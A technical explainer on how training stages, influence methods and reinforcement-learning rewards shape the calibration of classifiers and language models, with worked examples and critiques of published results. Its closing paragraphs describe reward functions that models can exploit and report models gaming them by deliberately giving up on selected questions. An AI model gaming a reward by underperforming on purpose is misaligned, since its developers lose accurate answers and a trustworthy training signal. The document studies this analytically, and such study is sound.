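"Dataset Cartography" uses "confidence" to mean the average probability a model gives an example's labelled answer over the epochs of training, so a confidently wrong answer gets a low value. Examples whose probability stays high are easy to learn, those whose probability stays low are hard to learn, and those whose probability varies a lot are ambiguous. Training on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions, gave 87.6% accuracy on a related test, against 86.0% with all the data. Hard examples often had bad labels. In a sample of the questions that a classifier flagged for low confidence, two of the researchers judged 67% to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones.

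Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, averaged the margin over $T$ epochs, using whatever label $y_i$ the dataset assigns:

$$\text{AUM}_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(z^{(t)}_{y_i}-\max_{k\ne y_i}z^{(t)}_k\Bigr)$$

If a picture of a bird has the label "dog", updates from other bird pictures push the model away from that label and keep the margin low. The researchers set a cutoff by moving some training images into an invented extra class, which was wrong for all of them, and taking the 99th percentile of those images' AUMs (area under the margin, the margin averaged over training). Removing the 17.8% of images below the cutoff from WebVision50, a dataset collected from web searches, reduced test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. The method works poorly when labelling mistakes are systematic. With 40% wrong labels on CIFAR-10,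 error after cleaning was 12.5% when the wrong labels were random, but 41.3% when the mislabelled images of each class all got the same wrong label.

The summaries can disagree, as two invented examples from a two-class problem show:

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct label, epochs 1–5 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 2 |
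| Mean | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUM | 1.22 | 0.08 |

The network's confidence rises steadily on A and fluctuates on B, yet A has the larger standard deviation and would count as more ambiguous. The mean, the standard deviation and AUM all ignore the order of the epochs and can't show when a change happened, so the log should keep the whole sequence of per-epoch values.

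Newer work confirms that these patterns partly repeat from run to run, but suggests that they depend on more than the data. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs, with ten seeds each. Their measure of how readily a network forgets each image had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same architecture. On the retinal scans, the correlation was at least 0.45 within an architecture but 0.30 between the two. Pleiss and colleagues reported 0.98 across architectures for AUM, though they trained their networks from scratch.

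The network had a 47% to 70% chance of relearning a forgotten image in the next epoch, so a typical lapse lasted about two epochs or less. A wrong answer at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of lasting damage. Showing the network the forgettable images more often produced no detectable improvement over uniform sampling. None of the 48 comparisons remained significant after correction, but with only three seeds per method, the experiments could detect only large gains.

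*Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions* (2025) extends the idea to generative models, whose tasks often have no single right answer. It counts a forgetting event when an example's loss rises back above a small threshold, so the count depends on the threshold.

All these logs track training examples, on which calibration can look perfect while it gets worse on new data. An engineer investigating calibration should also record the same sequences for the probe set, and identify each example by a permanent ID rather than its position in the dataset, because another seed can change the split.

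### The effect of one update on one probe

Suppose a logistic model gives a probe input $x_o$ the probability $p_o=\sigma(w\cdot x_o)$ of belonging to class 1, where $w$ holds the weights and $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. One gradient step on the log loss $\ell$ for a training input $x_u$ with label $y_u$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\nabla_w \ell(x_u,y_u)=\eta\,(y_u-p_u)\,x_u$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $p_u$ is the model's probability for the training input before the step. To first order, the probe's probability changes by its own gradient times this update:

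$$\Delta p_o\approx\nabla_w p_o\cdot\Delta w=p_o(1-p_o)\;\eta\,(y_u-p_u)\;(x_o\cdot x_u)$$

The change in confidence is large when the model is undecided about the probe, when it is wrong about the training example, and when the two inputs are similar. The general form for a neural network is $\Delta p_o\approx-\eta\,\nabla p_o\cdot\nabla\ell_u$, and similarity depends on gradients instead of raw inputs.

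A logistic model with weights (1, 0) gives the training input (2, 1), labelled 1, a probability of σ(2) = 0.881. With a step size of 1, the weight update is 0.119 × (2, 1) = (0.238, 0.119). This raises the log-odds of a probe (1, 1) from 1 to 1.358 and its probability from 0.731 to 0.795. The first-order formula gives 0.731 + 0.197 × 0.119 × 3 = 0.801, which is too high because the logistic curve flattens as the probability approaches 1. With a step size of 0.1, the error shrinks about a hundredfold, from 0.006 to 0.00006.

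This step leaves the model overconfident if fewer than 79.5% of inputs like the probe belong to class 1. It makes calibration worse if the share is below 76.3%, the midpoint between the probabilities before and after the step. For example, if the share is 73.1%, the model was calibrated before the step and is overconfident by 0.064 after it. If the share is 80%, the model was underconfident by 0.069 and is now almost calibrated.

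Accuracy doesn't change in this example, because both probabilities are above 0.5. Accuracy as a function of the weights is flat almost everywhere and jumps when an answer flips, so it has no useful gradient. ECE has the same jumps, and others when a confidence crosses a bin edge. The engineer should therefore attribute changes in log loss or the Brier score instead. In the example, log loss falls from 0.313 to 0.229 if the probe's label is 1, and rises from 1.313 to 1.587 if it is 0. Both scores include refinement, so an update can improve them and still harm calibration. For probes whose answers did not flip, the engineer can attribute the change in mean confidence directly, because it accounts for the whole change in their signed gap.

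### Adding up the effects over a run

TracIn, a method developed at Google, adds up these effects over many updates. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an ideal case in which every step uses one training example. The influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ is the total drop in the loss on $z'$ over all the steps that used $z$. Each step belongs to one example, so the influences of all $n$ examples add up to the whole change in loss between the first weights $w_0$ and the last weights $w_T$:

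$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{TracInIdeal}(z_i,z')=\ell(w_0,z')-\ell(w_T,z')$$

Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's exact effect among its members. The first-order effect is a sum over the batch, which solves that problem. On a small digit-recognition network, the first-order estimates for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. But this version needs the weights at every step, so the practical one uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

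$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\;g_i(z)\cdot g_i(z')$$

Here $g_i(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$ at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the step size since the previous checkpoint.

A positive score means the training example lowered the loss on the test example, and a negative score means the training example raised that loss. The formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints, and it takes the gradients from the first checkpoint after that use. The choice of checkpoint can change the estimate a lot. In the logistic example with a probe labelled 1, the step lowered the loss by 0.084. Gradients from before the step give an estimate of 0.096, while gradients from a checkpoint saved right after it give 0.043, because by then the model fits the training example better.

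Garima and colleagues tested the method by giving 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranking all the images by each image's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two older methods. Scores from the 30th checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while scores from the 150th exposed more mislabelled trucks. The researchers recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, since gradients are tiny after training has converged. But to explain overconfidence that appears late in a run, an engineer also needs late checkpoints. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also warns that outliers with very large gradients can get inflated scores.

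Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, applied a related score to the confidence that language models state in words. For each question, they retrieved training texts that resembled the question and answer, and others that resembled the request for a confidence number. They compared how closely each text's gradient aligned with the gradient of the model's response. For OLMo2-13B, a model with public training data, the texts about confidence aligned more closely in about 56% of comparisons. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the texts about the question aligned more closely in about 59%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may partly imitate how people express certainty.

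Leaving the stated number out of the calculation hardly changed the results. The paper takes this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the influence scores do little to explain why a model stated 0.9 rather than 0.6. The paper warns that individual scores are noisy and draws conclusions only from totals.

### Probability that moves to the likeliest answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the same one-step analysis to study fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a smaller dataset. For a choice among many possible outputs $y$ with probabilities $\pi$, they write

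$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

$G$ is the difference between the model's probabilities and the training target, $K$ measures the similarity of the two inputs through the network's gradients, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probability. In the logistic example, $G$ is −0.119, $K$ is 3 and $A$ is 0.269, so the log probability rises by about 0.096.

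Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples and scored many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts every 25 updates. The responses the models were trained to reproduce kept becoming more likely. Rephrasings the models had never seen became more likely at first and then less likely. Answers to other training questions also became more likely, which may explain why some fine-tuned models answer one question with facts from another.

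Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the preferred response in a pair over the rejected one. During DPO, the probability of both responses fell, as did that of every rephrasing the researchers tracked. The lost probability went to outputs that were already most likely. The total log probability of the most likely next word at each position in the preferred response rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

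Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Suppose a model chooses among four answers, and one gradient step with a step size of 1 on the logits pushes down the rejected one:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The step raises the logit of each remaining answer in proportion to its probability, so the most likely answer gains probability and all the others lose it. Its probability rises by 0.11, about three times the amount the rejected answer lost. If the most likely answer is wrong, the model becomes more confident in a mistake that no training example supported.

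The table leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If both answers were single words following the same prompt, the upward and downward pushes would cancel for every other word and there would be no squeezing. Longer responses diverge after a few words, and the pushes then act in different contexts and no longer cancel.

Ren and Sutherland also tested their explanation by changing the training. They first fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. This weakened the squeezing effect. After DPO, the model's answers won 65% to 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT, and 52% to 60% of those judged by Claude, against a model first fine-tuned only on the preferred responses.

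*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the analysis to models that process images and text, and also links squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to a reinforcement learning method, with a score that identifies harmful tokens before the update. A log of only the preferred and rejected responses would show that both lost probability but not which tokens gained it, so the log should also include the most likely token at each position.

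### When first-order estimates fail

The formulas so far assume plain gradient descent, but most optimisers also use earlier gradients. With momentum, each update includes a fraction of the previous one. Suppose the update before the logistic example was (−0.5, 0) and the fraction is 0.9. The new update is 0.9 × (−0.5, 0) + (0.238, 0.119) = (−0.212, 0.119), and the probe's probability falls from 0.731 to 0.713. An engineer who had logged only the current gradient would have predicted a rise. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that TracIn's ideal form unrealistically assumes single-example batches and no momentum. Adam also rescales each parameter's step using past gradients, and weight decay shrinks the weights regardless of the data.

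The log therefore needs to include the update the optimiser applied. For any optimiser, a small step changes a probe's loss by approximately $\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t)$. If the engineer chooses the probes before training, they can log this one number for each probe and step, instead of the full update, to show which steps changed the loss. To divide the effect among training examples, an analyst also has to follow earlier gradients through the optimiser's memory.

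Errors also build up over many steps. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how small changes to a language model's parameters affected its margins on particular facts. Their first-order model predicted the effects of new small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But all five of their preregistered predictions about forgetting failed. In one model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. With plain gradient descent, the effects stayed proportional to the size of the initial change for all 40 steps of the run, but with Adam they stayed proportional for only about ten.

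For some facts, Su and Zhang could still set a reliable upper limit on the chance of forgetting. The limit held in all 112 conditions when they accounted for how much a fact's sensitivity to updates changed during the run, but failed in 14 when they did not.

Widely spaced checkpoints also hide how updates interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make TracIn less accurate. Suppose the model in the logistic example trains on two identical copies of the training input. The first raises the probe's probability from 0.731 to 0.795, and the second raises it to 0.827. Step-by-step tracing attributes 0.064 of the increase to the first copy and 0.032 to the second. A score from a later checkpoint is the same for both. If the engineer removes either copy and retrains, the probability drops by only 0.032, although the two together raised it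 by 0.096.

### Replaying the run without the suspect data

The direct way to test a suspected cause is to train again without it. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this for single examples by training 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. The four models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical through step 199 of 9,536, which the researchers confirmed by comparing hashes of the weights. At step 200, three of them each got a different short passage in one of the batch's 256 rows, and the fourth kept the original data.

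Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two passages of ordinary prose predicted that passage better than models that had seen the other. The difference in log loss was 0.039 for one passage and 0.044 for the other, and the advantage held for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference, though they could have missed a difference smaller than 0.025 for one passage and 0.079 for the other. The weights still differed by 44% of the distance between models with different seeds, so distance between weights is a poor guide to differences in behaviour.

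Exact TracIn would attribute the early improvement to the passage and its disappearance to later examples. Comparing the final models from the replay and the original run shows only the effect that remained at the end of training. To explain a temporary rise in confidence, an engineer therefore has to compare the two runs at the checkpoints where the rise occurred.

An exact replay needs the same starting weights, data order, random seeds, optimiser state, learning-rate schedule and software. Seeds alone may not be enough. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) reports that the toolkit's seeds reproduce the data and splits exactly, but not necessarily every weight, because the code doesn't force the graphics processor to calculate deterministically. Measuring a model during training can also alter the run, for example by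 using up random numbers. The framework in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) therefore copies the model, optimiser and random-number state before each measurement and restores them afterwards. It is designed to give identical results in the same environment, but only statistically similar ones on different hardware.

The engineer also has to decide what "without the data" means. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) removes a training stage by starting the next stage from the checkpoint saved before the removed one began, with the momentum and learning-rate schedule reset. It removes a few bad updates by skipping them, leaving the momentum unchanged and letting the schedule advance. A third option is to replace the suspect examples with others, as Speck and Shepard did. These procedures can give different results, so the engineer should log which one they used.

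If an exact replay is impossible, a run with the data in a different order may be enough to measure the effect of a large group of examples. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added documents to the training data of the language model OLMo 2 and measured their effect against two comparison runs, the exact counterfactual and a run on the same data as the counterfactual in a different order. Both comparisons gave an average effect of 0.0221 in log loss per token. For a single document, changing the order typically shifted the loss by about 0.0075, a third of that effect, so one replay in a new order is weak evidence about one example.

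A replay takes as much compute as the training that followed the suspect data. If the data entered 90% of the way through and the engineer has a complete checkpoint from just before, the replay repeats only the last tenth of the run. If the data entered at the start, it repeats the whole run. Testing 1,000 examples one at a time takes 1,000 replays. Influence scores take much less compute per example because they need only gradients at a few checkpoints.

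A practical compromise is to use the scores to pick a group of suspect examples, including near-copies, and remove the whole group in one replay. A second replay should remove the same number of randomly chosen examples from the same batches. If calibration on the probe set recovers only in the first replay, and the result holds with another seed, the suspect examples probably caused the change.

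## Language models: how each training stage changes confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its developers train it in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with training on people's preferences, or with reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers earn rewards. Each stage can change the model's confidence, but different ways of measuring confidence can give different results.

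### Three kinds of confidence

Sequence probability is the probability that the model gives to the exact text it wrote. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens and shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers often take a root to correct for length:

$$P=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T, \qquad \bar P=P^{1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, given the prompt and the tokens already written. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that have the same meaning.

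Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It writes "Canberra" with probability 0.30, "It's Canberra" with probability 0.25 and "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.15, and otherwise names Sydney. The first response has a sequence probability of 0.30, agreement on Canberra across the different wordings is 0.70, and the model might state that it is 95% sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another. A log therefore needs a separate series for each measure.

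The log should also record the exact prompt used for each series, because asking a model to state its confidence can affect its accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested one model on five sets of maths problems, with and without this request. The request lowered average accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%. Stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.532), while token probabilities did much better (0.749).

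Rewording a question can also change the answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared asking a question six times in the same words with asking six paraphrases once each. The paraphrases gave a better measure of uncertainty without lowering accuracy. (Cox and colleagues call this better calibration, but they measured it by AUROC, which reflects only ranking.)

Agreement also depends on the number of samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of 10 samples on average, but only 56% of 50 samples. An engineer who switched from 10 samples to 50 would see confidence drop even though the model had not changed. The log entry for agreement should include the number of samples, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the rule for deciding that two answers mean the same.

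### From base model to assistant

GPT-4 is the best-known case of a model losing calibration in post-training. For its 2023 technical report, OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions, where each answer is a single letter and the probability of that letter is the confidence. ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. Developers seem to have stopped publishing this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

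Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied open questions instead. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the most common meaning as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers with a 70% share are right.

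Pretraining doesn't directly reward semantic calibration, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it could emerge anyway. Suppose that, on some group of questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of that answer less likely, until its share fell to 60%, would cut the model's log loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

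The next step is to assume that pretraining finds all the improvements that are easy for the model to learn. This adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. The prediction doesn't cover models that reason step by step, because they can't predict their answer before working it out, or models that have had preference training or reinforcement learning, which don't minimise log loss.

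More than 650 tests on four question sets mostly agreed with these predictions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well below 100% of the samples.

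Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of the post-training stages. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, the preference-training method described in the previous section. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss and DPO does not. It also fits the squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability to the most likely answer. But the DPO version had also trained on different data, and the comparison covers only one family of models, so it can't show that the loss function alone caused the difference.

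### Why rewarding only correct answers raises confidence

Many developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose that on some group of questions the model can narrow the choice to two answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. A model trained on log loss would learn to give the first answer 60% of the time, so its agreement would match its accuracy. If it gives the first answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

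$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

The reward keeps rising until $q=1$, so training pushes the model to give the first answer every time. Agreement rises from 0.6 to 1, but the first answer is still right only 60% of the time.

Ma and colleagues go further and claim that the best possible model puts all its probability on one exact response. But their own proof shows that any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. The reward therefore favours certainty about the answer, not its wording, and this is harmful when the model can't identify the right answer.

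The training algorithm can also worsen calibration. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of responses to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict chance outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the models overconfident, while two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, left them well calibrated. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO corrected the overconfidence.

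Dividing by the standard deviation can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, the model's predictions are all close to 0.9, and the reward is the negative Brier score. When the event happens, increasing the prediction raises the reward at a rate of 0.2. When it doesn't, increasing the prediction lowers the reward at a rate of 1.8. The average push is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.8 = −0.2, which correctly moves the prediction down towards 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pushes the same size, so the average becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and the prediction rises towards 1. A log of a training run should therefore include the algorithm and its normalisation as well as the reward.

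### A reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues, whose study appeared at ICML 2026, followed the confidence of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, during about 120 steps of GRPO on maths problems. They also introduced the positive calibration error, which is ECE with only the overconfident bins included:

$$\text{PCE}=\sum_{m:\ \text{confidence}_m>\text{accuracy}_m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl(\text{confidence}_m-\text{accuracy}_m\bigr)$$

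| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, AIME24 | about 0.88 | above 0.98 |
| Accuracy, AIME24 | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Accuracy, five benchmarks | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE, five benchmarks | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| PCE, five benchmarks | 0.312 | 0.362 |

AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American maths competition, contains only 30 problems. Ma and colleagues had the model answer each one several times, but if it tended to get the same problems right every time, the standard error of its accuracy would still be about 9 percentage points.

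The calibration figures have bigger problems. Ma and colleagues report that PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME24, but those figures match their average over five benchmarks. Their table lists 0.431 and 0.505 for AIME24 alone. PCE leaves out some of the terms in ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE, but their figures after training are 0.362 for PCE and 0.248 for ECE. Ma and colleagues must have calculated the two in different ways or made a mistake in one of them.

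The formula Ma and colleagues give for confidence, the plain product of the token probabilities, is also hard to believe. For a 1,000-token response to reach 0.88, the typical token would need a probability of 0.99987. They probably corrected for length by taking the *n*th root of the product for a response of *n* tokens, as *C$^2$GSPG* (2025), one of the methods they tested, does. With this correction, a 1,000-token response with a confidence of 0.98 has a raw probability of about two in a billion.

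The length-corrected confidence measures how predictable the typical token was, which need not equal the probability that the final answer is right. Padding can also raise it. If a model adds 100 completely predictable tokens to a 100-token response with a confidence of 0.90, confidence rises to 0.95 although the answer is the same. An analyst who has the individual token probabilities can recompute the series with another formula or from the final answer's tokens alone.

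Even with the right formula, the plotted confidence and the ECE in the table can't describe the same answers scored in the same way. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. On AIME24 after training, that difference is at least 0.98 − 0.425 = 0.555, but the reported ECE is 0.370.

The rise in confidence is more believable, because measuring it requires no bins and no comparison with other columns. If the plotted figures are right, wrong answers after training had a mean confidence of at least 0.965, which is what it would be if every right answer had a confidence of 1. Before training, the mean for all answers was 0.88, and wrong answers usually got lower confidence than right ones, so the model became more confident in its mistakes.

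### How a falling ECE can hide growing overconfidence

When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Reinforcement learning often raises both confidence and accuracy. If accuracy rises more, ECE falls, even though the model assigns higher confidence to the answers it still gets wrong.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages of text, and asked it to state its confidence. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

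| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With a reward for correctness alone, ECE fell on HotpotQA but rose on the other datasets, even though the model's stated confidence seems to have changed by the same amount on both. On HotpotQA, the trained model's ECE and Brier score both equalled its error rate of 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. Stating 100% confidence in every answer produces exactly these scores. The base model's mean confidence was at most about 0.93 on either kind of test. Confidence therefore rose by roughly 0.07 everywhere, but accuracy rose by 0.23 on HotpotQA and by less than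 0.01 elsewhere.

Ma and colleagues proposed PCE because they knew that rising accuracy can push ECE down. It helps when some bins are underconfident, but not when the model is overconfident throughout, because PCE and ECE are then the same. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 70% between two checkpoints, while the confidence of every answer rises from 0.80 to 0.95:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
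|---|---|---|
| ECE, PCE and signed gap | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.340 | 0.273 |
| Log loss | 0.916 | 0.935 |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The most direct sign of trouble is a rise in mean confidence in wrong answers. The engineer should calculate this mean on questions the model got wrong at both checkpoints, since otherwise it could rise just because the model learned to answer the questions it was least sure about. Accuracy and mean confidence also need separate series, because the signed gap between them doesn't show which one changed. A second probe set, on subjects outside the training data, helps because accuracy there may hardly change, as in the experiment by Damani and colleagues.

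### Training that rewards calibration

Damani and colleagues' own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$. This is highest at $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

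As the table shows, RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a separate run on maths problems, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with an accuracy of 72.7% compared with 72.9% for the ordinary reward. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR was better calibrated than the other models on unfamiliar datasets, but its ECE of 0.21 is still high.

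In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a longer answer. They used GRPO with a reward based on log loss and published results for several checkpoints. All values are percentages, and the calibration error is a version of ECE for sentences that can be partly right.

| Step | Calibration error | Brier score | Rank correlation of confidence with factuality |
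|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 51.1 |
| 1,500 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 52.7 |
| 3,000 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 54.2 |
| 4,500 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 55.8 |
| 5,667 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 57.0 |

This is close to an ideal calibration trajectory. The final row matches the result of a test in which every model scored the same fixed texts, so accuracy couldn't change and the whole improvement came from the confidence scores. An appendix to the paper expands the last column's abbreviation as "sample correctness" and presents the result as a gain in factual accuracy, but elsewhere the abbreviation stands for the rank correlation. When the models wrote their own texts, factuality was 0.73 both before and after GRPO.

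Measuring from step 0 makes the improvement look larger than it was, because step 0 came after a round of supervised fine-tuning. The original model, when simply asked for scores, had a calibration error of 6.0. Fine-tuning raised the error to 15.2, and GRPO then lowered it to 2.5. The original model's scores were not very useful, though, because their rank correlation with factuality was only 9.1%.

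The harm from supervised fine-tuning was to stated confidence, so it need not contradict the Mistral results, which concerned agreement. The difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues always took the most likely token when the model wrote its score. Suppose that for some kind of sentence the right score is 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would still write 10 every time, so its stated confidence would be far too high even though its token probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

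### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy conflicts with reducing calibration error when a model is overconfident. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so training that makes right answers more common also raises average confidence, which was already too high. They prove that in this case the direction that most improves accuracy works against the direction that reduces calibration error.

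The proof is incomplete because it treats accuracy as fixed when calculating how to reduce calibration error. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose right answers have an average confidence of 0.99 and wrong ones 0.97. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to right ones raises accuracy by 1 point but average confidence by only 0.02 points. Confidence can never gain more than accuracy in this way, because the two average confidences can't differ by more than 1. A conflict remains possible if training also raises the confidence of each answer, or if the calibration reward uses a fixed target for accuracy.

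The experiments by Ma and colleagues are better evidence than the proof. With Qwen3-14B, RLCR was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on all five maths benchmarks, by 2.4 to 6.7 percentage points. With Qwen3-8B, its average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 60.8% for DCPO, Ma and colleagues' own method, which also asks the model to state its confidence. DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward only to the confidence tokens. Some of these benchmarks are small, but the differences are consistently in the same direction. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with other models and data, so the loss seems to depend on the set-up.

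DCPO's confidence reward can encourage a model to overstate its confidence. It penalises the distance between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. If 70% of the group is right and the model can't tell which answers those are, the target is 0.85 for the right ones and 0.35 for the wrong ones. The average distance is smallest when the model states 0.85, which is 0.15 too high. DCPO still had a slightly lower average ECE than RLCR in the tests, at 0.128 compared with 0.139.

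Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards make the two goals compatible. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The model never gains by giving a worse answer or misstating its confidence if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

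The first condition makes reporting honest confidence the best choice. The second means that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets both, since both ratios equal −2 and $f(0)=g(0)=0$.

The Brier score alone fails the second condition. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Adding 1 for a right answer doesn't fix this if the penalty is log loss, because the honest answer still averages −0.07. LoVeC's reward has the same weakness, but the factuality of its texts stayed steady, which suggests that the model did not exploit it. Tan and colleagues found that models did exploit rewards of this kind on some real datasets, by giving up on selected questions.

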